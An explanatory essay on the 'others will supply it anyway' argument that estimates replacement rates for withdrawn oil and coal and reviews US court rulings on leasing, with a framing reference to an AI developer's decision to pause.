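# "Others will supply it anyway": how the argument has been tested in arms, fossil fuels and divestment, and what it implies for an AI developer's exit

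## What the claim says and how it can be tested

People who sell, finance or buy something harmful use the argument "someone else will supply it anyway" to say that if they stopped, another supplier would take their place and the harm would go on. In June 2019 President Donald Trump defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by predicting that the Saudis would otherwise "do business with the Russians or with the Chinese", as Talking Points Memo (2019) reported. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases the seabed off the United States to oil and gas companies, wrote in its *2024–2029 National OCS Oil and Gas Leasing Proposed Final Program* (2023) that air emissions from the energy sources that could replace offshore production often do more damage to health and the environment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that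 it no longer promises to pause regardless of what others do because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

These are predictions about how other people would behave, so evidence can count for or against them. That evidence does not settle whether replacement morally excuses a supplier.

### Replacement rate and net effect

A withdrawal happens when a supplier, investor, lender or buyer stops an activity it would otherwise have continued. The replacement rate, L, is the share of the withdrawn quantity that others make up. The net effect, 1 − L, is the fall in total output per unit withdrawn. If a supplier withdraws 100 units of a good and other suppliers produce 60 more than they otherwise would have, total output falls by 40 units, so L is 0.6 and the net effect is 0.4. Climate policy economists call the replacement rate "market leakage", hence the letter.

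A replacement rate means little without a stated region and period. A country that closes its coal mines and counts only its own coal will find no replacement, because the extra coal is mined elsewhere. In *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution*, published in The Regulatory Review, Max Sarinsky and Peter Howard of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity described a similar mistake by the US Department of the Interior. In judging a leasing plan, the department had assumed that a cut in global supply would leave consumption abroad unchanged.

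Whether other suppliers can step in also depends on the period considered. On 24 May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pushed through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. His justification in the State Department's *Emergency Notification of Arms Sales to Jordan, the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia* (2019) was partly that delay could leave the buyers without necessary parts and maintenance. A month later Trump predicted that the Saudis would turn to Russia or China. The two statements are consistent only if they refer to different periods or different goods. An air force that flies American aircraft can run short of American spare parts within months, while changing suppliers takes far longer.

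A replacement rate that holds for a small cut may not hold for a large one. Rivals may have enough spare capacity to replace 100 units but far too little to replace 10,000. This is a concern in the arms trade, where the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) put the American share of international sales at nearly 40 percent, more than twice Russia's.

### Three versions of the claim

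Taken literally, the claim is that L equals 1, so withdrawal doesn't change the total supplied. This is usually called perfect substitution. Trump's remark is a plain example, in which the same customer makes the same kind of purchase from another seller. BOEM relies on a closely related claim when it argues for new drilling. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists reduced oil imports among the potential benefits of its latest leasing proposal. If each new American barrel displaces an imported one, each barrel left in the ground means one more imported barrel. A government can consistently make both claims, but it can't also claim that the drilling gives the world more oil, because the world total doesn't change when L is 1.

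A weaker version puts L between 0 and 1, so the total falls by less than the amount withdrawn. Sarinsky and Howard, who argue for tighter leasing, estimate the rate for American oil at about 50 percent, meaning a barrel withheld at home lowers global supply by roughly half a barrel. By their account, Interior's analysts used a model of energy markets and put the rate close to 1. Both estimates imply partial replacement, but withdrawing 100 units lowers the total by 50 if L is 0.5 and by only 5 if L is 0.95. Someone who accepts that replacement is only partial can therefore still argue that withdrawal achieves too little to be worthwhile. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes roughly that line in judging that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one.

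The most ambitious version of the claim is that withdrawal backfires, either because total supply rises or because the replacement is worse. Cooper (2019), then an assistant secretary of state, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *Testimony of R. Clarke Cooper* that Russia and China were trying to replace the United States as the preferred arms supplier, and that they cared less about whether buyers would use the weapons to abuse human rights. He did not estimate how much of the trade they would take over. In July he repeated the argument to a Senate committee and was more certain that adversaries would exploit any opening, but he again gave no estimate.

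The replacement can come from somewhere other than a rival seller. In the White House's *Veto—S.J. Res. 36* (2019), Trump refused to block licences for making parts of guided bombs in Saudi Arabia, partly because he said that more civilians in Yemen were likely to become casualties without precision-guided munitions. He predicted that the war would continue with cruder weapons. BOEM's comparison covers other substitutes, such as oil from onshore wells or tankers, which bring air pollution closer to where people live and some added risk of spills. BOEM calculated monetary costs for these substitutes, but its figures there exclude greenhouse gas costs.

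Harm can rise even while output falls. Take the supplier who withdraws 100 units while others add 60, and suppose that each replacement unit does twice the harm of a withdrawn one. Output is down by 40, but 60 units at double the harm are equivalent to 120 of the original units, so total harm goes up by a fifth of what the supplier used to cause. In general, withdrawal makes matters worse when

L × (harm per replacement unit ÷ harm per withdrawn unit) > 1.

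At an L of 0.6, withdrawal backfires only if the replacement is more than about 1.7 times as harmful, and at 0.3 it has to be more than three times as harmful. Establishing the claim therefore requires evidence of both how much worse the other supplier is and how much of the gap it would fill.

A net rise in output, with L above 1, is harder to bring about. If other producers added more than the missing 100 units, the price would fall below its starting level, removing their reason to expand. Something besides price has to drive the increase, such as rivals racing one another or a new owner who extracts oil faster than the seller did. In a paper summarised by The Narwhal, Fergus Green of the London School of Economics and Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute discuss another possibility, the "green paradox". Fossil fuel producers who expect stricter climate policy may sell off their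 reserves early, even at disappointing prices. The strength of that motive will vary by fuel and place.

L can also fall below 0, when one withdrawal leads others to withdraw too. Sarinsky and Howard cite a study in which each ton of emissions that the United States pledged to cut brought pledges of more than six tons from other countries. Pledges are easier to make than cuts, and governments that announce targets in the same years may be responding to the same pressures, so the figure is weak evidence about actual output. Still, it shows why a replacement rate measured on one supplier may be a poor guide to what happens once others react to the example.

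### How price brings in replacements

In an ordinary market, replacement works through price. When a supplier leaves, buyers want more at the old price than the remaining suppliers make. The price then rises, leading other producers to make more and buyers to take less, until the gap closes. Economists measure each response with an elasticity. The supply elasticity (η) is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity (ε) is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and it is negative because they buy less.

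If one supplier withdraws 100 units from a market of 10,000 in which η is 0.6 and ε is −0.4, the price rises by about 1%. Other producers then supply roughly 60 more units and buyers take roughly 40 fewer, which closes the gap, so L is again about 0.6. L would be higher if producers were more responsive to price or buyers were less so.

Perfect substitution therefore occurs only in extreme cases, where buyers take the same quantity whatever the price or other producers can supply any extra amount without a price rise. Sarinsky and Howard object that fossil fuels meet neither condition. Companies want to extract from federal land mainly because it is cheap, so replacement fuel costs more. At the higher price, people burn less fuel and renewable energy competes better.

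Both elasticities tend to grow with time. Within a month, producers can do little beyond working their existing wells harder, and most drivers keep the car they have. Over ten years, companies can open new fields and drivers can buy a different car. Some supply may take even longer to respond. BOEM expects in its *11th National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Draft Proposed Program* (2025) that production in newly available areas may not begin for a decade or more, and would then continue for another 30 to 40 years or longer. Because producers and buyers both become more flexible, L does not necessarily rise over time.

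Elasticities work best for goods that many sellers offer in nearly identical form. Crude oil comes fairly close, but a fighter aircraft does not, because its buyer also needs training, maintenance and spare parts suited to it. For such goods, the switching cost (what a buyer must spend or give up to change supplier) can matter more than the price.

### Forms of withdrawal

The word "withdrawal" covers several acts, and what others would have to replace differs from one to the next.

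- Stop producing. An owner closes a mine, or a government stops leasing land to drillers. The missing quantity is comparatively easy to count, and other producers replace it if they expand.
- Sell the operation. The mine or oil field continues under a new owner, so output need not fall at all on the day of the sale. What matters is whether the buyer runs it longer, harder or less carefully than the seller would have.
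- Sell the shares. Divestment means selling, or refusing to hold, a firm's shares or bonds for reasons other than return. The firm keeps its wells and factories, and its output changes only if the sale affects its decisions, for instance by raising its cost of capital, the return investors require before they will fund it.
- Refuse a loan. A bank declines to finance a project, and the borrower looks for another lender, pays more, or gives the project up. The replacement to look for is another lender's money.
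- Refuse to buy. A country, a company or a shopper stops purchasing the good. Replacement then comes from other buyers, because the unsold goods become cheaper.

Leakage can follow a cut in demand as well as a restriction on supply. To illustrate Green and Denniss's argument, The Narwhal imagines that the Canadian province of Manitoba electrifies all its transport overnight. Producers would have millions of litres of gasoline left to sell more cheaply elsewhere, and drivers there could burn some of it. Producers might also cut their output, which would preserve more of Manitoba's saving. An economist who dismisses a drilling ban because of leakage should therefore also ask how much leakage a fall in demand would cause.

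When an AI developer pauses, it stops production, but the relevant total is the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date, rather than a fixed number of units on a market. Replacement occurs when another developer reaches the level the first would have reached.

### Why the answer is hard to observe

L compares what happens after a withdrawal with what would have happened without it, and only one of the two can be observed. Suppose a supplier leaves, taking 100 units off the market, and a year later the other suppliers are producing 80 more than before. The replacement rate appears to be 0.8. But if their output would have grown by 20 units anyway, the true rate is 0.6, and if it would have shrunk by 20, the true rate is 1. Growth in total output doesn't settle the question either, because world oil output may rise every year after a country stops drilling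 and still be lower than it would have been. Researchers have to estimate the case they can't observe, and they do so in three main ways.

Models estimate how much of a withdrawn supply others would replace. An analyst takes elasticities measured in earlier studies, removes the withdrawn quantity and calculates where supply and demand would meet again. BOEM uses a model called MarketSim, which it documents in *Consumer Surplus and Energy Substitutes for OCS Oil and Gas Production* (2023), to estimate what would replace offshore oil and gas. Agencies use models before they decide because a model can address a withdrawal that nobody has tried yet. The result depends on the elasticities and on what the analyst assumes about the future. A lease may produce for decades after a ten-year wait, so those assumptions extend well past the middle of the century. Sarinsky and Howard criticise Interior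 for assuming that the world's oil and gas consumption would continue unabated for 70 years, which they argue inflates the estimate of replacement.

A natural experiment uses an event that removes supply for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a strike or a storm that shuts offshore platforms. Because the market did not cause the event, researchers can more safely treat what rivals do next as a response to the shortage. They observe real producers and buyers, so they don't need to assume an elasticity in advance. But most such events are short, and producers don't open a new oil field to cover a two-week strike. A brief interruption can therefore understate how much rivals would replace after a permanent exit. It can also understate how far buyers would cut back, so the estimate of replacement may be too low or too high.

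Case histories of particular withdrawals record which supplier left, who replaced it, how long that took and what the buyer lost in the meantime. The Stimson Center examined two cases in which the United States suspended or curtailed arms transfers, looking at where the recipients then bought their weapons and which powers they aligned with. Such studies can reveal obstacles that a price model leaves out, such as aircraft that cannot operate with another country's equipment. But the cases are few, and governments choose when to withdraw. If they mostly withdraw when they expect the buyer to have no other supplier, replacement will look rarer in the record than it is. The Stimson Center presents its two cases as grounds for further study, including quantitative work on arms transfer data.

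## How much of a withdrawn barrel of oil is replaced

Crude oil is a good test case for perfect substitution. Companies sell it on a world market, refiners can swap one producer's barrels for another's within limits, and economists have spent decades measuring how producers and drivers respond to its price.

### From a closed field to a formula

If the owner of a profitable oil field shuts it for good, the price of oil rises. At the higher price, a shale company drills a well that would have lost money the month before, and another operator puts off closing an old platform. Some commuters work from home one more day a week, and a household choosing between a petrol car and an electric one picks the electric. The extra output and the reduced consumption together equal the closed field's lost output, and L is the share that comes from extra output.

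Many producers replace none of the withdrawn oil. A low-cost field already running at full capacity adds nothing, because its owner would have pumped the same oil at the old price. Only producers who change their plans when the price moves contribute to the supply elasticity.

The formula follows from the condition that producers sell exactly as much as buyers take. Let S(p) be the amount all producers would supply at price p, D(p) the amount buyers would take, and q the output of the closed field. Then

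S(p) − q = D(p).

If q goes up by one barrel, the price has to change to keep the two sides equal. Write S′ and D′ for the change in supply and in demand when the price rises by a dollar, so that S′ is positive and D′ is negative. Differentiating both sides with respect to q gives

S′ × (dp/dq) − 1 = D′ × (dp/dq), and therefore dp/dq = 1 ÷ (S′ − D′).

The price rises further when producers and buyers respond weakly, since it then takes a bigger increase to close the gap. Other producers add S′ barrels for each dollar on the price, so the amount they add per withdrawn barrel is

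L = S′ ÷ (S′ − D′).

Multiplying the top and bottom by price over quantity turns the slopes into elasticities:

L = η ÷ (η − ε).

Because ε is negative, the denominator is the sum of the two responses, and L is the producers' share of that sum. If producers and buyers respond equally strongly, L is one half. The same formula applies when a buyer withdraws, with the two elasticities swapped.

L is 0 if other producers can't raise output at any price (η = 0), or if buyers would abandon oil altogether at the slightest price rise. It reaches 1 only if buyers would use the same amount of oil at any price (ε = 0), or if other producers would supply any amount at the current price (η is infinite). Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive the formula in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, written for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington,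 and argue that neither of these last two cases is plausible. Drivers use less fuel when it gets expensive, and swings in demand move the oil price, which wouldn't happen if producers would supply any amount at the current price. The derivation assumes only that the supply curve slopes upward and the demand curve slopes downward, so it doesn't depend on a particular theory of how oil companies compete.

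### Putting numbers on the two elasticities

Prest and colleagues began with more than 29 published studies of demand and left out those that looked only at the first month or so after a price change, when drivers can do little. Many of the remaining 24 had measured demand for gasoline. Crude makes up about half of the pump price, so a 10 percent rise in the price of crude raises the pump price by about 5 percent, and Prest and colleagues halved the gasoline figures to match. They then dropped three estimates as implausible: −0.04, −0.05 and −1.21. The other 21 run from −0.12 to −0.53 and average −0.33. For supply, they found only nine estimates, even after including figures from simulation models. These lie between 0.25 and 0.55 and average 0.42.

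With those averages, L is 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.33), or 56 percent. In a market of 100 million barrels a day, a country that withdrew 1 million would raise the price by about 1.3 percent, or less than a dollar when oil costs $65 a barrel. Other producers would add roughly 560,000 barrels a day, and buyers would use about 440,000 fewer.

A replacement rate of 0.95 would require producers, buyers or both to behave very differently. If the demand elasticity stays at −0.33, other producers would have to raise output by more than 6 percent for every 1 percent rise in price, about 15 times the average estimate. If the supply elasticity stays at 0.42, buyers would have to cut consumption by only about 0.02 percent for the same price rise, roughly half the smallest response that Prest and colleagues rejected as implausible. Anyone who puts L near 1 for oil, as analysts at the US Department of the Interior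 have done, has to defend one of those two figures or a combination in between.

Prest and colleagues also tested how much L depends on the choice of studies. They drew one supply estimate and one demand estimate at random from their lists, calculated L, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average was 57 percent. The most extreme pairings in the lists give about 32 percent and 82 percent.

### Cleaner and dirtier replacement oil

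Some oil causes more emissions than other oil, so the comparison of harm per unit applies here too. Companies need a great deal of energy to extract and process the heavy bitumen in Canada's oil sands. If a cleaner barrel replaces an oil-sands barrel, emissions fall even where output doesn't. Prest and colleagues therefore write the change in emissions per withdrawn barrel as

− (emissions of the withdrawn barrel) + L × (emissions of the replacement barrel).

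The emissions figures come from a database of 586 oil and gas fields that account for about two-thirds of world supply. They cover everything from extracting the oil to burning the fuel. The average barrel causes emissions equivalent to about 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a barrel from oil sands causes about 650.

When an oil-sands barrel is withdrawn and L is 57 percent, the fall in emissions depends on which oil replaces it. If the replacement is average oil, it emits 0.57 × 520, or about 300 kilograms, so emissions fall by roughly 350. If the replacement comes from other oil sands, it emits about 370 and emissions fall by only 280. Prest and colleagues give reasons to expect some replacement from other oil sands. Refineries built for heavy crude may look for more of it when one supplier leaves, and a closed field frees space in the pipelines that serve its neighbours. In both cases,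 the cut is about half of the withdrawn barrel's emissions. For an average barrel replaced by average oil, the saving is 220 kilograms, or 43 percent.

The correction is modest because burning the fuel accounts for three-quarters of emissions on average, and those emissions vary little from one crude to another. The gaps between crudes widen when warming is measured over 20 years instead of 100, because methane's strong but short-lived warming then counts for more. Oil from the Permian Basin, the large shale region of Texas and New Mexico, has about average emissions on the 100-year measure. On the 20-year measure, its emissions rise to 680 kilograms a barrel, nearly level with the oil sands, and the saving from withdrawing a Permian barrel rises from about 230 kilograms to 350.

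Light oil emits about 500 kilograms a barrel on average, and oil sands about 650. Even if oil sands supplied the whole replacement, withdrawing light oil would raise emissions only if L, the share replaced, were above 77 percent (500 ÷ 650). Prest and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of nine kinds of withdrawn oil and 17 sources of replacement, 1.53 million in all. Emissions fell in 98.7 percent of them. In the central cases, the drop was 40 to 50 percent of the withdrawn barrel's emissions.

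That percentage depends on how the simulations calculated L. They all used the formula, which can give an L of 1 only if an elasticity is zero or infinite, and their lists of elasticities contain neither value. If L is in the range the literature implies, the simulations give strong grounds for thinking that dirtier replacement oil rarely cancels the benefit, but they don't independently test whether L is in that range.

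A smaller correction is needed because some buyers who use less oil switch to another form of energy. An electric car charged from today's American grid causes about a quarter of the emissions per mile of a gasoline car, or about a third on the average grid worldwide. Prest and colleagues leave this out of their totals because few drivers had an alternative to oil in the past. As electric cars spread, electricity will replace more of the 44 percent that buyers give up, causing a fraction of the emissions the oil would have caused. Easier switching would also lower L.

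### What companies did when taxes changed

Many things move the oil price at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a change in output the price caused. Tax reforms offer a cleaner test. A production tax takes a share of the revenue from each barrel, so to the company paying it, an increase is much like a fall in the oil price that applies in one country only. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, Review of Economic Studies, 2026) used 84 such reforms between 2000 and 2019. Of these, 54 were increases and 30 were cuts, both averaging about five percentage points.

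The data cover 98 percent of world oil output. The study compares what a company did in a country that changed its tax with what the same company did elsewhere over the same years. This controls for anything that affects the company everywhere, such as its finances or its oil price forecast.

Companies responded mainly by looking for less oil. Each extra percentage point of tax reduced spending on exploration by 2.6 percent and the amount of oil discovered by about 4.3 percent. The fall in exploration was about 2 percent in the first five years and about 4 percent after that. Output from conventional fields that companies had already found did not change measurably, which fits earlier research, because output depends largely on the reservoir once the wells are drilled. Output from unconventional deposits such as shale fell by about 6 percent per point of tax, though that estimate is based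 on far fewer observations.

A company might also replace its own lost output by moving rigs and crews to a country with lower taxes. Ahlvik and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, since a company's exploration in one country did not respond to the taxes it faced in others. For companies that operate in only one or two countries, the test was too imprecise to show whether this happens.

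Their comparison can't measure replacement through the world price, because a higher price reaches taxed and untaxed countries alike. To estimate it, they put the measured responses into a model of 26,740 oil fields and simulated an extra 20-point production tax, levied from 2020 to 2100 by the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A cut shared by so many producers leaves fewer outsiders to respond, but producers elsewhere still offset 47 to 73 percent of it. The lower figure comes from a demand elasticity of −0.5 and the higher one from −0.2. Both are model results, as nobody has observed a tax like this.

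In the simple formula, with a demand elasticity of −0.5, an L of 47 percent corresponds to a supply elasticity of about 0.44. With a demand elasticity of −0.2, an L of 73 percent corresponds to about 0.54. Both are near the 0.42 average that Prest and colleagues took from the older literature, although the match is rough because the model counts only producers outside the OECD as replacements. The two teams used different evidence on supply, so their agreement gives the supply estimates some support. Both relied on earlier studies for demand, so errors in those studies would affect both results.

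### Why some estimates are much lower or higher

*Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022), a policy brief from Canada's Ivey Energy Centre, gives a leakage rate (L) of 23 percent in a worked example for the Alberta oil sands. The working-paper version of *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) gives 80 to 91 percent for a small country that acts alone.

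| Estimate | What is withdrawn | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* | Alberta oil sands | 0.15 | −0.5 | 23% |
| Prest and colleagues | A barrel anywhere | 0.42 | −0.33 | 56% |
| Ahlvik and colleagues, published version | Output lost to a 20-point OECD tax | Model of individual fields | −0.5 to −0.2 | 47–73% |
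| Ahlvik and colleagues, 2022 version | Output of one small country | 1.96 | −0.5 to −0.2 | 80–91% |

The lowest and highest figures come from the same formula, but each uses a supply elasticity suited to a different question. The Ivey brief's supply elasticity of 0.15 is in line with studies of how producers react over a few months, while its demand elasticity of −0.5 assumes buyers have years to adjust. The brief recommends long-run values for a permanent closure. With 0.42 in place of 0.15, its calculation gives 46 percent. It also cites Branko Bošković and Andrew Leach's study of a similar oil-sands project, which estimated 65 percent.

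The 1.96 has the opposite problem. In the published version, Ahlvik and colleagues give it as the response of exploration to the after-tax price. Exploration leads to output only after years, often more than a decade, and in the meantime most oil comes from fields that companies have already found. A replacement rate of 80 to 91 percent might describe a distant time when nearly all production depends on new discoveries, but it is a poor guide to the next 20 years.

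The country's small size does not explain the high figure. L is a share, so as long as the cut is small relative to the market, the formula gives the same L for 10,000 barrels a day as for a million. A small producer's exit moves the world price too little to notice, but it still leaves the same fraction of the withdrawn barrels in the ground.

### What raises or lowers the rate

In the OECD simulation by Ahlvik and colleagues, producers elsewhere offset 16 to 37 percent of the cut in the first five years, because only unconventional fields can respond that quickly and the OECD has most of them. By 2100 they offset 58 to 82 percent. The share rises over time because oil companies react slowly. After one Norwegian tax reform, companies took a year to change their licensing and three to five years to change their drilling.

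Buyers also take time to adjust, but the model holds the elasticity of demand fixed for 80 years. In the estimates for gasoline collected in the Ivey brief, the long-run elasticity is about ten times the short-run one. Ahlvik and colleagues acknowledge that demand will probably become more flexible, which would reduce the later figures.

The share replaced also depends on the price of oil at the time of the withdrawal. When oil is expensive, companies have already developed most of the fields worth developing, so a further price rise adds little supply. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, whose figures the Ivey brief reproduces, calculated a supply elasticity of 0.13 at $110 a barrel, 0.46 at $70 and 0.80 at $60. Combined with a demand elasticity of −0.33, these give an L of about 28, 58 and 71 percent. The same closure would therefore reduce oil consumption more than twice as much at $110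 as at $60, if demand were equally responsive at each price.

All of this assumes that the field would otherwise have kept producing. If its owner was about to close it anyway, the withdrawal removes no oil for others to replace. Sellers of carbon credits call this requirement "additionality". It causes problems in practice because the cheapest field to buy out is one whose costs are just below the oil price, since its owner gives up the least. A small fall in price could have closed that field without any payment. An observer who counts such a closure as a withdrawal will see no change in world production and may wrongly attribute this to replacement.

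Members of OPEC, a cartel of oil-exporting countries, hold back output to support the price, so some have spare wells they could turn on quickly. If OPEC wants to keep the price where it was, it can open enough of them to bring the price back down, and L will be close to 1 while the spare capacity lasts. If it keeps to its production limits, the price stays up and only producers outside OPEC respond. An average elasticity from past decades combines periods when OPEC did each.

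Prest and colleagues cite research that finds OPEC about twice as responsive to price as the average producer in the short run, and they run a case in which OPEC supplies all the replacement oil. But that case changes only how clean the replacement oil is. They draw L from the same distribution as before, so the case doesn't test how L would change if OPEC chose to fill the gap. Ahlvik and colleagues also leave strategic behaviour out of their model. They found that taxes had much the same effect on exploration when they excluded OPEC members, which supports the tax estimates but doesn't address spare capacity.

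Harold Hotelling's classic 1931 economic model implies that L is zero in the long run. In the model, the owner of a fixed stock of a resource will eventually sell all of it and decides only when. If every oil producer is like this, a higher price leads them to pump sooner but can't increase the total they sell. Keeping a barrel underground for good then cuts the world's cumulative consumption by a full barrel. The model therefore conflicts with both the claim that others will supply the oil and the estimate that L is 56 percent.

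Prest and colleagues reply that the model has weak empirical support and that it leaves no oil in the ground. If cheap alternatives eventually make some reserves unsaleable, a higher oil price means that fewer are left unused. Even under Hotelling's assumptions, replacement would happen in the near term and warm the planet sooner. Hotelling also assumes that the owner has a known stock, but Ahlvik and colleagues find that companies discover less oil when taxes leave them less of the price, so the stock depends on what oil earns. A weaker form of the point still holds, because once companies have used up the cheap reserves, extra output will cost more, supply will become less elastic, and L will fall.

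### Objections to the elasticities

Nobody can observe L directly, so Prest and colleagues rely on the formula, and critics can fairly ask how far to trust the elasticities in it. But L depends on the ratio of the two elasticities, so it stays at 56 percent even if economists have overestimated both by half. Errors matter when they affect one elasticity more than the other, as in the Ivey example, which combined a short-run supply figure with a long-run demand figure.

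Prest and colleagues also removed three demand estimates by judgement, but this hardly affects the result. Putting them back moves the average from −0.33 to about −0.35 and L from 56 to 55 percent. A stronger objection is that the estimates are less independent than their number implies. Several of the 21 are surveys of other studies, some research teams produced both a demand and a supply estimate, and one of the nine supply estimates is Prest's own. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the spread in the lists.

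Elasticities measured in the past may also not hold for the coming decades. The shale boom made American production more responsive to price, so older supply estimates may be too low, which would understate L. Electric cars give drivers an alternative to gasoline, which makes older demand estimates too low and would overstate L. Prest and colleagues don't claim to know which effect will be larger. They recommend reviewing the evidence at least every five years, and sooner after a large change in policy or technology.

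Recent evidence supports the most important assumption, that buyers cut back when supply shrinks. *Cleansing Oil* (Sousa 2026, an unpublished draft) uses monthly world data from 2002 to 2024, excluding 2020, to study the effects of news about future oil supply. It measures each shock by how far oil futures moved in a short window around a scheduled OPEC announcement. After a shock that raised the oil price by 10 percent, consumption of petroleum products fell sharply, with the largest falls in jet fuel, gasoline and diesel, and people bought more hybrid and electric cars. These results are hard to reconcile with an ε of zero.

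It is weaker evidence on how large ε is. The price rise faded within about eight months, too soon for most drivers to replace a car. Industrial output also fell by up to 0.85 percent, so part of the drop in fuel use came from a slower economy rather than from buyers responding to the price. Sousa found that production of lignite, a low-grade coal, went up. A dirtier fuel therefore replaced some of the energy from oil, and a replacement rate that counts only barrels of oil leaves this out.

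The 56 percent figure doesn't automatically apply to natural gas or coal. Gas travels largely through pipeline networks that are only partly connected, so its price differs between regions and a distant producer may be unable to replace lost supply. That lowers L, at least until someone builds a new connection. But gas also competes with coal in power stations, which is partly why Prest and colleagues left it out of their study. If a gas field closes and the power stations it served burn coal instead, other gas may replace very little of the lost supply, but emissions may fall by much less than the low L implies, or even rise.

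## How courts and agencies have ruled on the claim

When a government approves a mine or an oil field, it often argues that other producers would supply the fuel anyway, and opponents can challenge that reasoning in court. Judges can rule on the challenge without estimating L themselves. American courts ask whether the agency's files support the replacement rate it assumed. In a planning appeal in New South Wales, the court makes the decision itself and weighs the experts' evidence directly.

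### Coal from Wyoming

In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land for mining, finished its environmental review of four coal tracts in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The tracts held about two billion tons of coal, enough to keep one existing mine open for another four years and a second for another nine. Together the two mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of American coal. Burning that coal released about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6 percent of US emissions.

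Federal law required BLM to compare leasing the tracts with not leasing them, the "no action" alternative. BLM concluded that national emissions would be about the same either way, because other mines would supply the coal. It relied on government forecasts that population and electricity use would grow and that coal would remain the largest source of power. But a forecast of rising demand doesn't show what buyers would do if a fifth of the supply disappeared and the price went up.

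Two environmental groups sued, and in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017) a three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit held unanimously that BLM had acted arbitrarily in assuming that other mines would replace the coal. BLM had given no figures for how much coal other mines held, how fast they could mine it or what it would cost. It had written that the replacement coal would be more expensive, but had not considered that power companies might then burn less coal. The court added that it would have rejected the assumption even with better data, because the assumption contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

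One of BLM's main sources also undercut its conclusion. A 2008 report by the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, modelled how changes in the cost of mining and transporting coal would affect its use. In the model, a 52 percent higher delivered price in 2030 reduced American coal use by 16 percent, and a 29 percent lower price increased it by 7 percent. Dividing the change in use by the change in price gives demand elasticities of roughly −0.3 and −0.24. At −0.3, other mines could replace 95 percent of the lost coal only if they raised output by nearly 6 percent for each 1 percent rise in price.

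Wyoming, which joined the case on BLM's side, offered a better defence, arguing that the replacement coal would come from elsewhere in the same basin at the same low cost. If the basin had enough cheap coal and mines able to expand, supply would be very elastic and L could be close to 1. The judges did not test this argument because BLM had never made it, and had instead pointed in its documents to mines outside the basin.

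The victory had little immediate effect on mining. The Tenth Circuit ordered BLM to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already digging coal on three of the four tracts. BLM also argued that it would have issued the leases even if it had found a difference in emissions. The judges declined to consider this because BLM had raised it too late. American environmental law allows an agency to choose the more harmful option if it discloses the harm and explains the choice.

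### Oil under the Beaufort Sea

Sarinsky and Howard write in The Regulatory Review that, after the coal ruling, the Interior Department moved from assuming perfect substitution to using MarketSim, a model that found nearly perfect substitution. This account simplifies the history. Prest and colleagues' example of the perfect-substitution argument is an analysis of offshore drilling that BOEM, the department's offshore leasing agency, published in 2016, a year before the ruling.

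The Ninth Circuit reviewed BOEM's modelling in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020). Hilcorp wanted to extract about 120 million barrels of oil from the Liberty field, off Alaska. BOEM estimated that producing and burning this oil would emit the equivalent of 64.6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, and that without the project, replacement energy would emit 89.9 million tons. By these estimates, leaving the oil in the ground would raise emissions by about 25 million tons.

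BOEM explained that the replacement oil would come from places with weaker environmental standards and would travel further. But its estimate implies emissions of about 750 kilograms for each barrel left at Liberty, against about 540 for each barrel produced there. An average barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes only about 650, on the figures that Prest and colleagues use. The replacement oil would therefore have to be dirtier than average oil-sands crude, even if other producers replaced every barrel.

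The environmental groups blamed BOEM's model, which allowed the project to affect energy use in the United States but held oil consumption abroad fixed, even though people there would also burn less if Hilcorp left the oil in the ground. BOEM acknowledged this effect but left the resulting change in emissions out of its comparison.

By a rough calculation, the missing effect is about as large as the advantage BOEM claimed for drilling. At the replacement rate of about 56 percent found for oil, leaving 120 million barrels in the ground would cut world consumption by some 53 million barrels. At average emissions per barrel, that would save about 27 million tons of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 25 million tons by which BOEM's estimate favoured drilling. Some of the saving would occur in the United States, where BOEM had already allowed for changes in consumption, so the whole amount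 can't be added to its estimate.

BOEM replied that the Liberty field was too small to have more than a negligible effect on the world oil price and on consumption abroad. But a field's size doesn't change the share of its oil that other suppliers would replace, and BOEM had counted all the emissions from that replacement supply.

BOEM also said that it lacked reliable data on consumption abroad. The Ninth Circuit judges were not persuaded, because the challengers had submitted studies that made such estimates. In one, the Stockholm Environment Institute used figures from BOEM's own report to estimate the Keystone oil pipeline's effect on world consumption, and found an increase ten times as large as the domestic one. BOEM called the studies' assumptions simplistic. The judges pointed out that BOEM's own model assumed nearly constant demand for oil and gas over 40 to 70 years and an unlimited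 supply of foreign oil.

The court is less careful with quantities. It reports a BOEM estimate that not drilling would reduce oil consumption by one, four or six billion barrels, depending on the price. Liberty holds about 120 million barrels, so the estimate must refer to a much larger amount of leasing or contain an error. The ruling doesn't depend on the estimate. The judges required BOEM to estimate the foreign emissions or explain properly why it couldn't, and they cancelled its approval of the project. They also found that the government had not adequately assessed the harm to polar bears.

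The judges accepted one important part of BOEM's approach, that an agency may judge a project by its net effect. The challengers had argued that BOEM unfairly counted only direct emissions if Hilcorp drilled but counted replacement emissions if it didn't. The judges disagreed, because subtracting the replacement emissions from the project's total would have produced the same difference between the two options.

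Sarinsky and Howard reported that by 2021 the Interior Department had tried to correct the omission of foreign consumption, but they still objected to the model's long-range demand forecast.

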